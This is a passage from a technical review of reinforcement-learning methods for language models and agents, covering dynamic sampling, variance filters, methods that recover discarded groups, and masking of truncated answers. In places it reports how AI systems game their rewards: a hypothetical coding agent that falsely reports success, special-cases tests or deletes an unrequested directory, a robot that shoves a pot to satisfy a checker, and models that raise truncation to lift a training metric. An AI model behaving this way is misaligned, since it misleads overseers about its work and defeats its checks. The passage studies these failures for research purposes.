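The average gain is 6.9 points under PPO and between 0.8 and 2.9 points under the three methods with group baselines, as one would expect if low-variance groups do more harm when their advantages are not zero. With 512 test tasks, differences of one or two points are within sampling error. The Sokoban gain under PPO is much larger, but its size is uncertain because *RAGEN-2* reports results ranging from 12.9% to 17% without the filter and from 23.6% to 38% with it for nominally the same set-up.

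*RAGEN-2* tested whether variance itself matters by training four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the tasks ranked by variance. The agents reached 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, so the high-variance tasks were more useful for training.

In another comparison, an unfiltered agent peaked at 17% and later collapsed, while one trained on the higher-variance half of the tasks reached 44%. An agent trained on the *lower*-variance half reached 29% and did not collapse. Almost half of the improvement therefore appeared even when the trainer kept the tasks that the filter is meant to discard. Using less data per iteration may itself have some stabilising effect.

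### Filtering tasks compared with filtering rollouts

A variance filter changes which tasks the agent trains on. To test whether this explained the gain, *RAGEN-2* ran a version that kept all eight tasks but only half of each task's rollouts, those with the highest and lowest rewards.

| Sokoban, 3-billion-parameter agent | Rollouts per update | Success | Input dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 128 | 12.9% | 0.83 |
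| Filter tasks | 50.6 on average | 23.6% | 1.80 |
| Filter rollouts within each task | 64 | 16.8% | 0.20 |

The result supports a weaker claim than *RAGEN-2*'s conclusion that the benefit does not come from a biased choice of tasks. Filtering within tasks gave an improvement of 3.9 points and filtering tasks gave 10.7, so the change in the mix of tasks could account for most of the difference. The last column also fits poorly with the theory of template collapse, because filtering rollouts raised success while input dependence fell by three quarters.

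### When the benefit disappears

Reward variance helps identify informative tasks only if the agent's behaviour causes it. *RAGEN-2* varied the randomness of FrozenLake's moves from 0% to 100%. The filtered agent had a clear advantage up to 50% randomness, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. At those levels, rollouts of the same task ended differently mostly by luck, so the filter was selecting tasks for their noise. An agent that works with unreliable websites or tests could face the same problem, because the filter can't distinguish a task with erratic grading from one of medium difficulty.

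The filter can also fail when every task is informative. In one FrozenLake run under GRPO, it lowered success by 5 points. The lowest reward variance in the batch was about 40% of the mean, so the filter could only discard useful data. *RAGEN-2* suggests checking beforehand how unevenly variance is spread across tasks, by dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. This ratio was 0.33 in the FrozenLake run and above 1.1 in two Sokoban runs where filtering helped, though three runs are too few to establish a threshold.

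Filtering did not stop the agents' reasoning from getting shorter. *RAGEN-2* found that reasoning shortened in all eight runs it examined, including a filtered Sokoban run. These experiments are more relevant to agents than results on single answers because they involved acting over several turns, but rollouts in the games ended after ten actions. Sokoban also gives partial credit for each box, so failed rollouts can differ in reward, whereas on a long task with one pass/fail score they would all receive the same reward.

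### Answer length in DLER

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied how dynamic sampling affects the length of a model's answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer, and gave truncated answers a reward of 0. Early in training, all 16 answers received a reward of 0 on nearly half of the tasks, mainly because they all hit the limit. Later, all 16 answers were correct on nearly 40% of the tasks, and most of those answers were short.

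*DLER* compared two training runs that differed only in whether they used dynamic sampling. Without it, average response length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, length fell quickly and then rose again. *DLER* attributes the plateau in the first run to easy tasks, which came to dominate the batch and trained the model to answer too briefly.

This explanation would fail under GRPO without a KL penalty, because all-correct groups would have no influence. *DLER*, however, subtracts the group mean from each reward and then normalises the results across the batch, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the batch mean is taken over tokens, as the notation suggests, long failures make it negative.

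For example, a batch might contain a mixed group, with 8 correct answers of 2,000 tokens and 8 truncated ones of 4,000, and an easy group, with 16 correct answers of 1,000 tokens. After the first step, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 in the mixed group and 0 in the easy one. The average over all tokens is −0.125, so subtracting it gives every token in the easy group an advantage of +0.125 before the final division.

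A constant advantage $c$ has no effect on the expected update when all tokens count equally, but it does if the trainer first averages the loss over each answer's length $L$, as in the GRPO objective that *DLER* starts from. The expected update is then $c\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[1/L]$, which shortens answers. This would explain the plateau, and it would mean the effect occurs only with this combination of normalisation and loss.

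The size of the effect on the model's behaviour is harder to judge, because the reported lengths are averages over training batches and the filter changes which answers those batches contain. On AIME, the full recipe used fewer tokens and was more accurate than a run with neither dynamic sampling nor the looser clipping. The corresponding worry for an agent is that easy tasks teach it to stop after a few tool calls, but an experiment on single answers cannot test this.

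### Why removing all-wrong groups helped plain REINFORCE

Xiong and colleagues tested the two halves of the filter separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with four answers per task, using plain REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Removing groups in which every answer was wrong greatly improved training reward, while removing groups in which every answer was correct had little effect. Removing both kinds of group, a method they call Reinforce-Rej, gave an average score of 28.5% on three benchmarks, against 24.2% for plain REINFORCE and 28.4% for GRPO. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were 56.4%, 53.9% and 56.3%, in the same order.

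The harm that all-wrong groups cause under plain REINFORCE doesn't show that they also harm GRPO. Plain REINFORCE subtracts no baseline, so every answer in such a group has an advantage of −1, and the update pushes the model away from all four. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves no such gradient for a filter to remove.

In plain REINFORCE, all-wrong groups contribute part of the correct expected update. For groups of $n$ fresh answers, ignoring clipping and length weighting, the total expected update for a task with pass rate $p$ is $2\nabla p$, of which all-wrong groups supply $(1-p)^{n-1}\nabla p$. With groups of four, that is 6% of the total at a pass rate of one half and 36% at one tenth, so removing all-wrong groups weakens the expected update most on hard tasks. Training still improved without them, which suggests that the problem with them was noise or instability.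 Xiong and colleagues likewise suspect high variance and misleading gradients.

They also conclude that GRPO outperforms plain REINFORCE mainly because it implicitly ignores all-wrong groups. One of their own variants casts doubt on this. Subtracting the group mean from each reward also gives all-wrong groups zero advantage, but it did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point.

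The finding is more relevant to agents trained with PPO, where a group of failures can also have non-zero advantages. The size of the effect would still differ, because PPO penalises a failure only by as much as its second model overestimated the reward. When the agent has failed a task many times, an accurate prediction is close to the failure reward, so a filter could remove only a small penalty.

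## What the discarded groups contain, and methods that learn from them

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and the hidden tests fail every time. In one attempt the agent reports that it could not find the fault. In another it says the bug is fixed, and in a third it deletes a directory it was not asked to touch. A pass/fail grader gives all eight a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0. Every advantage is also 0 when all eight attempts pass, even if one patch is clean, another took five times as many commands as it needed, and a third only special-cases the test.

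Attempts in the same group that earn the same reward get the same advantage, because the advantage is computed from the reward and the group baseline. This happens whether or not the trainer keeps the group, and it also happens in groups that mix successes and failures. In a mixed group, an honest report of failure gets the same negative advantage as a false announcement of success, and a patch that passes by recognising the test gets the same positive advantage as a clean one.

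Discarding the group does lose the record of its rollouts if the trainer logs only those it trains on. It also loses any additional signal, such as a penalty for destructive commands, if the filter checks only whether the rollouts passed, as *DAPO*'s does.

Losing this record may matter most for exploits. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds through an exploit and the other seven fail, that attempt gets the largest advantage GRPO can give, so the exploit should spread. Once all eight attempts use it, the group has zero variance, and the trainer counts the task as solved and discards the rollouts that show the exploit. This sequence and the claim about honest and false reports are both inferred from the formula. None of the experiments below sorted discarded rollouts by honesty, but several measured wasted length, destructive commands or exploits.

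### Drift in behaviour the reward does not measure

Answers can keep getting longer on problems a model already solves. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a trillion parameters on mathematics without human-written solutions. Answers to simple questions that the model got right on its first attempt lengthened throughout training. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length, with little gain in reward.

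Tang and colleagues attribute the growth in answer length to their loss, which sums over all tokens and so gives long correct answers more weight. When they averaged over each answer's length instead, length stayed flat. They did not isolate zero-variance groups or test a filter, and a question answered correctly on the first attempt may still produce failures among the other 15. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to write longer answers from mixed groups and then did the same on easy questions. If so, keeping the all-correct groups would not have helped unless the reward also penalized length.

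In another of their runs, a loose format rule did not check the text after the answer, and the model began to append garbled text without ever stopping. Response length rose quickly while the reward stayed flat. A stricter rule requiring the response to end after the answer fixed the problem.

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger change in a model that covers English and eight Indian languages. The model was trained using GRPO with dynamic sampling on mathematics, structured output, office tools and multiple-choice questions, and no term in the reward concerned language. On a test where the model gives short answers from a passage in an Indian language, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Its score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 36.5 to 17.2, but its score on the English version of the test improved.

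In groups that contained answers in both scripts, however, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. Most of the difference came from structured output and office tools, where field names and English commands can satisfy the grader. The answers also differed in length and correctness, so script may not have caused the difference, but training may still have partly rewarded the drift.

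Missing logs prevented a fuller answer. Dynamic sampling had removed 22% of all completions, and the surviving files did not identify which ones, so Raj and colleagues could not reconstruct the selection bias. They do give a formula for its effect on the mix of tasks. If environment $e$ supplies a share $s_e$ of the groups and a fraction $m_e$ of them have mixed rewards, its share of the retained groups is

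$$s'_e = \frac{s_e m_e}{\sum_k s_k m_k}.$$

If two environments each supply half of the groups, and 80% of the groups from one and 20% from the other are mixed, the two environments make up 80% and 20% of the retained groups. This shift does not change the reward gradient, but it changes what an auditor sees. For instance, the 0.168 figure describes only the retained groups, and the discarded ones might have differed. Logging the task, language and number of successes for each discarded group would have been enough to recover the original shares. Measuring the language of the discarded answers would also have required their text.

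The opportunity to correct such a drift can also disappear. In fresh samples from the model, 1.7% of groups contained answers in both scripts at step 20, 0.9% at step 30 and none at step 40. By then, even a reward for answering in the right language would not have distinguished between answers in the same group.

A group without reward differences does not seem to cause drift by itself. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to repair software, and essentially none of its rollouts succeeded. When rewarded only for the outcome, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per rollout at both the start and the end of training, in both runs. The drift in the other two studies therefore more likely spread from groups that did produce a gradient. Two runs of one small agent are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the arithmetic, since a group with equal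 rewards produces no gradient.

### When a second signal produces a gradient

Most methods that recover zero-variance groups add a score for something other than the outcome. If $O$ is the outcome, $\Phi$ the additional score and $\beta$ its weight, the reward is $R = O + \beta\Phi$. Li and Shi split its variance within a group as follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

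In a zero-variance group, the first and last terms vanish and the whole signal comes from $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$, so there is a signal only if the rollouts differ in $\Phi$. In software repair, an obvious candidate for partial credit is the fraction of hidden tests that pass. That fraction was zero in all 156 rollouts by a 30-billion-parameter model, so it would have provided no signal.

The size of the weight $\beta$ also has no effect on the advantages in a zero-variance group, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. A rough success grouped with three equally clean successes therefore gets the same advantage as a failure grouped with three successes.

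### Signals from the model's own probabilities

The easiest additional score to obtain comes from the model itself. RL-ZVP, a method from 2025, uses the entropy at each token, which is high where the model's probability is spread over many possible next tokens. In zero-variance groups it gives high-entropy tokens a higher advantage, on the assumption that the model made a real choice at those points. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, object that entropy is high both when a model is exploring a good alternative and when it is confused.

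Their own method, Contrastive Policy Optimization or CPO, uses the reference answer. After the model has written a response, the trainer computes the probability of each token a second time, with the reference answer $y^*$ in the prompt:

$$\delta_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y^*, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to token $t$. A negative $\delta_t$ means that the model would have been less likely to write the token if it had known the answer. In a zero-variance group, the token's advantage is $\alpha\delta_t$, with $\alpha = 0.025$, so the sign of $\delta_t$ alone determines the direction of the update. In other groups, CPO adds $\alpha\delta_t$ to the ordinary advantage but limits its size so that it cannot reverse the advantage's sign.

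Xu and colleagues checked the signal by stopping responses at a suspect token and sampling 16 continuations. Accuracy was about 57% where the token's probability was similar with and without the reference answer, and about 48% where the reference answer had cut that probability to a tenth. Tokens with a strongly positive $\delta_t$ did not lead to higher accuracy, so the signal is better at identifying mistakes than good steps.

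They also ran the most direct test of whether discarded groups are useful, by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on zero-variance groups. Scores are averages over seven benchmarks, with a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The model scored 62.3 before this training, 61.3 after training with RL-ZVP and 64.5 after training with CPO.

The gap of one point is too small to show that RL-ZVP does harm. Xu and colleagues report no spread for this test, and repeated runs of GRPO, DAPO and CPO in their main experiment had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.1 points. Xu and colleagues also developed the competing method. In their full training runs, RL-ZVP averaged 1.8 points less than GRPO on one model and 1.9 points more on another. CPO's gain of 2.2 points is better evidence that the discarded groups contain something to learn, though on the two AIME competitions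 the gain amounts to three problems.

CPO needs a reference answer for every task and adds about 20% to training time. It may also discourage careful checking. A model that has seen the answer may be less likely to check its work, so $\delta_t$ could turn negative on tokens where the model does check. To prevent this, the prompt with the reference answer includes instructions to verify the work and correct errors, but no experiment measured whether they help. CPO would probably be harder to apply to agents, since a long task rarely has a single reference solution.

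### Penalising actions

Some bad behaviour is easy to detect by rule even when progress is hard to judge. *RLVP* checks each action as the agent takes it. It penalises the tokens that produced a rule-breaking action, such as a destructive command or a call made before a required check, and gives credit for an action that meets a requirement. The trainer normalises these scores separately from the outcome reward and then adds the two.

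On TerminalBench, where agents work in a command line, Li and Shi compared this method with outcome-only training over five runs of a 4-billion-parameter agent. Violations fell from 3.71 per rollout with outcome-only training to 0.66 with penalties. Both agents solved few tasks, 12% with outcome-only training and 10% with penalties, and the difference was within the noise. The penalised agent took about 13 productive actions per rollout, compared with about 4 for the other agent, so it did not reduce violations by doing less.

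The software-repair experiment shows the effect in groups that consist almost entirely of failures. With rewards for the outcome alone, the agent's behaviour stayed about the same. With penalties and credits, productive actions rose to 6.5 per rollout in one run and 11.4 in the other. Part of that rise is expected, because the credits rewarded running tests and making edits. But repeated errors and untested edits also fell, and the agent received no credit for reducing those. The agent still solved nothing, so the experiment shows a change in behaviour but no gain in ability.

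Penalties can also fail, because an agent can avoid all of them by doing nothing, and the outcome reward supplies no gradient when every rollout in a group fails. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained a theorem prover only on a penalty for errors, its success rate fell to nearly zero in all three runs. The outcome reward has to keep the agent working, which it can do only if some groups contain both successes and failures.

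Poorly chosen rules can recreate the trap even with an outcome reward. On a simulated airline service desk, generic rules such as confirming before acting had little to do with whether the customer's request was met. The agent learned to avoid the risky calls altogether, and its reward collapsed. Rules derived from the airline's actual policy removed the harm but on average did no better than the outcome reward alone.

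A model could judge rollouts for behaviour that nobody can write a rule for. Such judgments helped detect failures but did not work as a training reward. On the airline tasks, the agent's own model predicted failures better than the rules did, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63 against 0.23. When the same judgments were used as the training reward, the task score fell from 0.01 to 0, whereas training on outcomes alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. In a separate customer-service test, a judge that caught every violation was still useless for training. Li and Shi attribute this to its false alarms, which made up about 6% of its reports. These results suggest that the false claim of success in the opening example may be hard to train against, because recognising such a claim often requires interpreting what the agent wrote.

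### Scoring how a task was done

Robots offer measurements that text does not, such as how hard an arm struck something. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, trained models that control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images and instructions. Their reward is

$$R = \text{success} + \lambda q, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1. By default it depends on the largest force applied to any object other than the target. Because $\lambda$ is below 1, every success still outranks every failure. The method leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so small differences in quality stay small. It keeps dynamic sampling but discards a group only if the combined rewards are all equal.

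Across four tasks, Prism-GRPO needed 22% to 56% fewer rollouts than GRPO with a pass/fail reward to reach the same success rate. Any score that breaks ties keeps groups from being filtered out, so Deng and colleagues also replaced $q$ with a random number. The table shows the share of rollouts saved in reaching the pass/fail baseline's success rate, discounted for unwanted contacts.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Lifting a pot: quality | Lifting a pot: random | Moving a can: quality | Moving a can: random |
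|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | never reached | 41% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 49% | never reached | 48% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 45% | never reached | 41% | never reached |

On the first task, the control clearly supports the quality score. On the second, random numbers produced more than half of the saving at the two lower weights, though they barely improved the quality of the movements. Random rewards should have no effect on the average update, but Deng and colleagues suggest that clipping makes the noise reinforce actions the model is already likely to take. A faster rise in success is therefore weak evidence that a method has extracted information from discarded groups, unless the method also beats a random score.

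The can-moving task also has successful rollouts that exploit the checker. The instruction is to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the checker uses only the final positions of the two objects, so the robot can pass by shoving the pot towards the can. Across five runs of each method, the share of such rollouts ranged from 0.7% to 7.0% under pass/fail GRPO, from 0.6% to 20.0% under RL-ZVP, and from 0.6% to 1.3% under Prism-GRPO. Entropy does not depend on whether the robot lifted or shoved, so RL-ZVP can strengthen either behaviour. In 25 trials of each method on a real robot, the robot shoved the pot five times under RL-ZVP, once under pass/fail GRPO and never under Prism-GRPO.

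Prism-GRPO uses its quality score in every group, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the groups that a filter would have discarded. The score also helps only if better execution tends to go with success. Deng and colleagues prove that their update improves both when the two gradients do not conflict, but they assume this condition because checking it in a full model would take too much computation. The condition could easily fail in other settings. For instance, a coding agent rewarded for using fewer commands might stop running tests.

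### Changing where the attempt starts

A trainer can also keep the pass/fail reward and alter the task until the group contains both passes and failures. For hard questions, *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds material to the prompt and lets the model try again. One version of the prompt contains a correct answer from a stronger model and a wrong answer from the model in training, both unlabelled. Another lists the model's own wrong answers and labels them as wrong. This addresses an error that every rollout in the group shares, which GRPO would not penalise.

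With a 27-billion-parameter teacher, this method raised a 0.8-billion-parameter model's average score on 16 image-and-text benchmarks to 50.3, compared with 45.5 for GRPO with the same schedule of repeated questions. The method applies to every question with a pass rate below one half, so the gain does not come from all-failed groups alone. The gain also depends on a teacher that can solve the task.

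In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) do the reverse for questions that have become too easy. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each of 7,500 mathematics questions 128 times, and selected the 2,147 questions it got wrong one to seven times. A training group of 16 answers to one of these questions is often all correct.

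For each question they took one wrong answer and cut it off at nine different points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They then measured how often the model still reached the correct answer when it continued from each cut, and kept the prefix $s$ that brought the pass rate $p(q,s)$ closest to a target $\tau$ of one half:

$$s^{(q)} = \arg\min_s \lvert p(q,s) - \tau \rvert$$

Training on these unfinished wrong answers raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same questions without the prefixes reached only 40.7%, so the questions could still improve the model, but only when the prefixes were added. Training on an equal number of new questions of medium difficulty reached 44.0%. Cutting every wrong answer at half its length, which avoids the search for the best prefix, reached 44.3%.

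After training, the model was better at recovering from a wrong start but worse at continuing from a correct one. When Kim and colleagues gave it the first 30% of a wrong answer to questions it sometimes missed, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 points for the original model. When they gave it the first 30% of a correct answer, its accuracy rose to 65.5%, compared with 70.3% for the original model. Training had apparently made the model less likely to follow the reasoning it was given, even when that reasoning was sound.

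Another 2,455 questions produced no wrong answer in 128 attempts, so the method could not use them. It also cannot separate clean successes from exploits, because the reward is still pass or fail. Using it on agents would be harder in practice than using it on mathematics, because a half-finished attempt by an agent includes the files it has changed and the programs it has started. The trainer would have to restore all of these before the agent could continue.

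## Masking answers cut off by a token limit

Overlong filtering discards single answers based on their length, unlike dynamic sampling, which discards whole groups based on reward. Trainers cap the number of tokens in an answer to limit the compute used for generation. When an answer reaches the cap, generation stops, usually before the model has stated a result, and a grader that looks for a final answer marks the truncated text as wrong. Overlong filtering applies a loss mask to these answers. Most of the evidence comes from models that write one long answer to a maths or programming question. Agents can also run out of turns or time, which further complicates the choice of whether to mask.

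### The case for masking

*DAPO* argues for masking on the grounds that giving cut-off answers a failing score punishes sound reasoning along with bad. If a model works correctly on a competition problem for 20,000 tokens and hits the token limit two lines before the result, the failing score counts against all the correct steps. Besides the accuracy gain already described, masking made *DAPO*'s training more stable.

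Some truncated answers contain sound reasoning that needed more tokens, so a failing score mislabels them. In others, the model has lost track of the problem or is repeating one paragraph, and it would have failed under any cap. Masking these answers discards a correct failing score. A short cap cuts off a lot of sound reasoning, while a cap several times longer than a typical answer mostly cuts off answers that would never have ended.

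Masking is also harder to justify when the token limit is part of the task, because a response cut off before it gives an answer is useless, even if the text up to that point was good.

### The soft length penalty

*DAPO*'s alternative makes the approach to the cap gradual. It adds a second term to the reward for correctness:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[6pt] -1, & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

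Here $|y|$ is the answer's length, $L_{\max}$ is the cap of 20,480 tokens, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the penalty zone, 4,096 tokens. The penalty is 0 for answers of up to 16,384 tokens, 0.5 at 18,432 tokens, and 1 at the cap. Two correct answers of 17,000 and 20,000 tokens lose 0.15 and 0.88, so training favors the shorter one even though neither was cut off.

*DAPO* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Even at the length cap, a correct answer keeps a reward of at least 0 and scores higher than every wrong answer. A truncated answer with no result gets −2. This extra penalty can push short wrong answers above the group average, as in the earlier example. If a group of $G$ answers has $n$ correct and $k$ truncated, and every finished answer is short enough to avoid the length penalty, a wrong answer's reward minus the group mean is $(k-2n)/G$. This is positive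 when there are more than twice as many truncated answers as correct ones. In a group of 16 with 2 correct and 6 truncated answers, the update would reinforce the 8 wrong ones.

*DAPO*'s ablation adds the penalty to a run that already had the mask. The published objective doesn't include a mask, so it is unclear whether the mask stayed on. If it did, truncated answers would have affected the update only by lowering the group's baseline, and the answers that finished inside the penalty zone would have been the ones directly pushing the model towards brevity.

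### A model with three actions

A toy model helps to show how masking can affect the rate of truncation. Suppose that, for a given question, a model can only do three things: finish with the right answer (probability 0.3), finish with a wrong one (0.5), or be cut off (0.2). The probabilities come from a softmax over three adjustable numbers, the logits $z_j$, so that $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. A right answer has a reward of 1 and the other two outcomes have 0. With advantages $A_j$ that are not standardised, the expected gradient for each logit is

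$$g_j = p_j\Big(A_j-\sum_k p_kA_k\Big),$$

and a small step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes the probabilities by

$$\Delta p_j \approx \eta\,p_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k p_kg_k\Big).$$

If the trainer scores cut-off answers as failures, the baseline is 0.3 and the advantages are 0.7 for correct answers and −0.3 for both wrong and cut-off ones. Dropping cut-off answers before computing the baseline raises it to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, because only 80% of the answers finished. The advantages are then 0.625 for correct answers and −0.375 for wrong ones. Masking cut-off answers after computing the baseline leaves it at 0.3 and sets their advantage to 0.

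| Treatment | Gradient: right | Gradient: wrong | Gradient: cut off | Change in cut-off probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failure | 0.21 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.0072η |
| Dropped before the baseline | 0.1875 | −0.1875 | 0 | +0.0075η |
| Masked after the baseline | 0.192 | −0.18 | −0.012 | +0.0046η |

Under both masks the model becomes more likely to be cut off, although neither raises the logit for that outcome. When cut-off answers are dropped before the baseline is computed, for example, the right answer's logit rises by 0.1875η and the wrong answer's falls by the same amount. The wrong answer started out more probable, so before rescaling it loses about 0.094η of probability while the right one gains only 0.056η. The softmax then rescales all three probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the cut-off outcome a share of the difference.

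For general probabilities $r$ (right), $w$ (wrong) and $c$ (cut off), dropping before the baseline gives

$$\Delta p_{\text{cut}} \approx \eta\,c\,\frac{rw}{r+w}\,(w-r).$$

The cut-off probability rises only when wrong answers are more common than right ones. If the 0.3 and 0.5 are swapped, it falls by 0.0075η instead. When masking is applied after the baseline is computed, wrong answers must outnumber right ones by a wider margin for the cut-off probability to rise. With $c=0.2$, the probability of a wrong answer has to exceed about 0.44. In the toy model, masking therefore encourages truncation on questions the model mostly gets wrong, and the effect reverses as the model improves.

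This toy model is an illustration, not a finding about real models. It treats being cut off as a single choice, whereas a language model reaches the token limit through thousands of token choices. An update that discourages long wrong answers may also discourage the habits that lead to truncation. The toy model leaves out this effect because it treats the outcomes as unrelated.

### The three treatments compared at a short cap

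He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with 16 answers per question and a cap of 8,000 tokens per answer. The cap truncated about 40% of answers at the start of training.

When truncated answers were scored as failures, overall training accuracy rose during the first 100 steps, mainly because fewer answers hit the token limit. Accuracy among finished answers dropped sharply over the same period, though the model was not necessarily reasoning worse. The answers that used to be cut off were probably to harder questions, so they lowered the average once they began to finish.

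When the trainer dropped truncated answers before computing the baseline, the pattern reversed. Accuracy among finished answers rose, but the share of truncated answers climbed steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He et al. regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which finishing fewer answers improved the figure measured during training. Masking truncated answers after computing the baseline gave results in between, and overall accuracy still rose.

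On AIME 2024 with a 32,000-token limit, all three models had the same accuracy, and the one trained without masking used fewer tokens. He and colleagues suggest that masking may not have helped because, as more answers hit the token limit during training, fewer were left to train on.

Training under a short cap without the mask shortened the model's answers in He and colleagues' main run, but not permanently. The 8,000-token stage cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while AIME accuracy stayed similar when the test allowed 32,000 tokens. Length and accuracy both increased after they raised the cap. In a separate comparison, a run that moved from an 8,000-token cap to 16,000 at step 540 reached about the same final accuracy as one capped at 16,000 throughout, roughly 60%, and saved about 100 hours of training. They therefore kept the negative advantages for cut-off answers.

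### When the baseline ignores unfinished answers

A newer experiment found a much larger rise in truncation under PPO, whose baseline comes from a second model, the critic. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, point out that a trainer can mask truncated answers in the critic's training as well as in the update to the main model. The critic then learns the average reward of finished answers alone. If $C$ is the event that an answer finishes and the critic's prediction $V$ is accurate, the expected update from finished answers is

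$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-V)\,\nabla\log\pi \,\big|\, C\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid C], \qquad V=\mathbb{E}[R\mid C].$$

Masking cut-off answers in PPO corresponds to dropping them before computing the baseline. The objective becomes the average reward among answers that finish, so a model can score well by finishing only when it is likely to succeed. This result treats each answer as a single action, and it may not hold exactly when the critic makes a prediction at every token, as the critic did in the experiments.

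Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 open-ended programming problems with a cap of 32,768 tokens. With both masks on, the reward among finished answers improved, but the share of truncated answers approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Masking truncated answers only in the main model's update gave the highest overall reward of the three runs, with less truncation. Without any mask, the reward collapsed repeatedly.

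Masking was therefore useful here, provided the baseline still counted unfinished answers, but it did not make training reliable. Two of three repeated runs collapsed when the mask applied only to the main model's update, and the same method also collapsed on mathematics. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the remaining instability to noise in the critic's training, and adding two changes to the critic prevented collapse in all three repeats. GRPO has no critic, so the failure of the unmasked PPO run is weak evidence for masking in GRPO. Leaving unfinished answers out of the baseline shifts the objective in both PPO and GRPO.

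### Why the results depend on the cap

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested overlong filtering at four token limits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in successive stages, and in each stage compared runs with and without the mask from the same starting point. The mask clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers were initially cut off. It helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and hurt at 32,000. The table gives accuracy in percent after the last of these stages.

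| Training at 32,000 tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, tested at 32,000 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Unmasked, tested at 32,000 | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked, tested at 64,000 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Unmasked, tested at 64,000 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The gaps on AIME are small. Each AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from sampling alone, so the 1.2-point gap is barely larger than the noise in the difference. But the gaps are in the same direction on all four tests, and the gap on the newer programming test is almost 3 points.

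*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* attributes the result to the unmasked model's more concise answers, more of which fit within the budget. The AIME scores are consistent with this, since the gaps shrink to 0.6 and 0.3 points when the test allows 64,000 tokens. But the gap on the newer programming test does not shrink, so conciseness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The result also contradicts an earlier claim by the developers of the coding model DeepCoder that overlong filtering helps a model use longer budgets at test time.

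Masking helped at 8,000 tokens in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* but not in He and colleagues' experiment, and this difference is harder to explain. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* attributes its gain to the large share of truncated answers, but that share was even larger in He and colleagues' experiment. The difficulty of the questions may matter more. The 8,000-token stage in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used relatively simple questions, most of which the much larger DeepSeek-R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. If the model being trained answered most of them correctly, the toy model would predict that truncation falls even with a mask. The average answer did shorten during that stage, from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. This explanation is a conjecture, because the starting models also differed.

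The two experiments also measured different things. Each stage of the *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* comparison started from the model trained with masking in the previous stage, so it could not show whether a model trained without masking would have caught up later. Early differences did tend to fade in that recipe. Running the 8,000-token stage for 1,200, 1,600 or 2,300 steps produced somewhat different scores, but the scores were similar after the 16,000-token stage.

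### What the truncated answers contain

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics and also found that masking helped substantially with a cap of 8,000 tokens but little with a cap of 20,000. Among the truncated answers, repetitive text that never reached an end was more common under the longer cap, while extended reasoning that had not yet gone wrong was more common under the shorter one. This supports the view that masking is useful to the extent that the cap cuts off sound reasoning.

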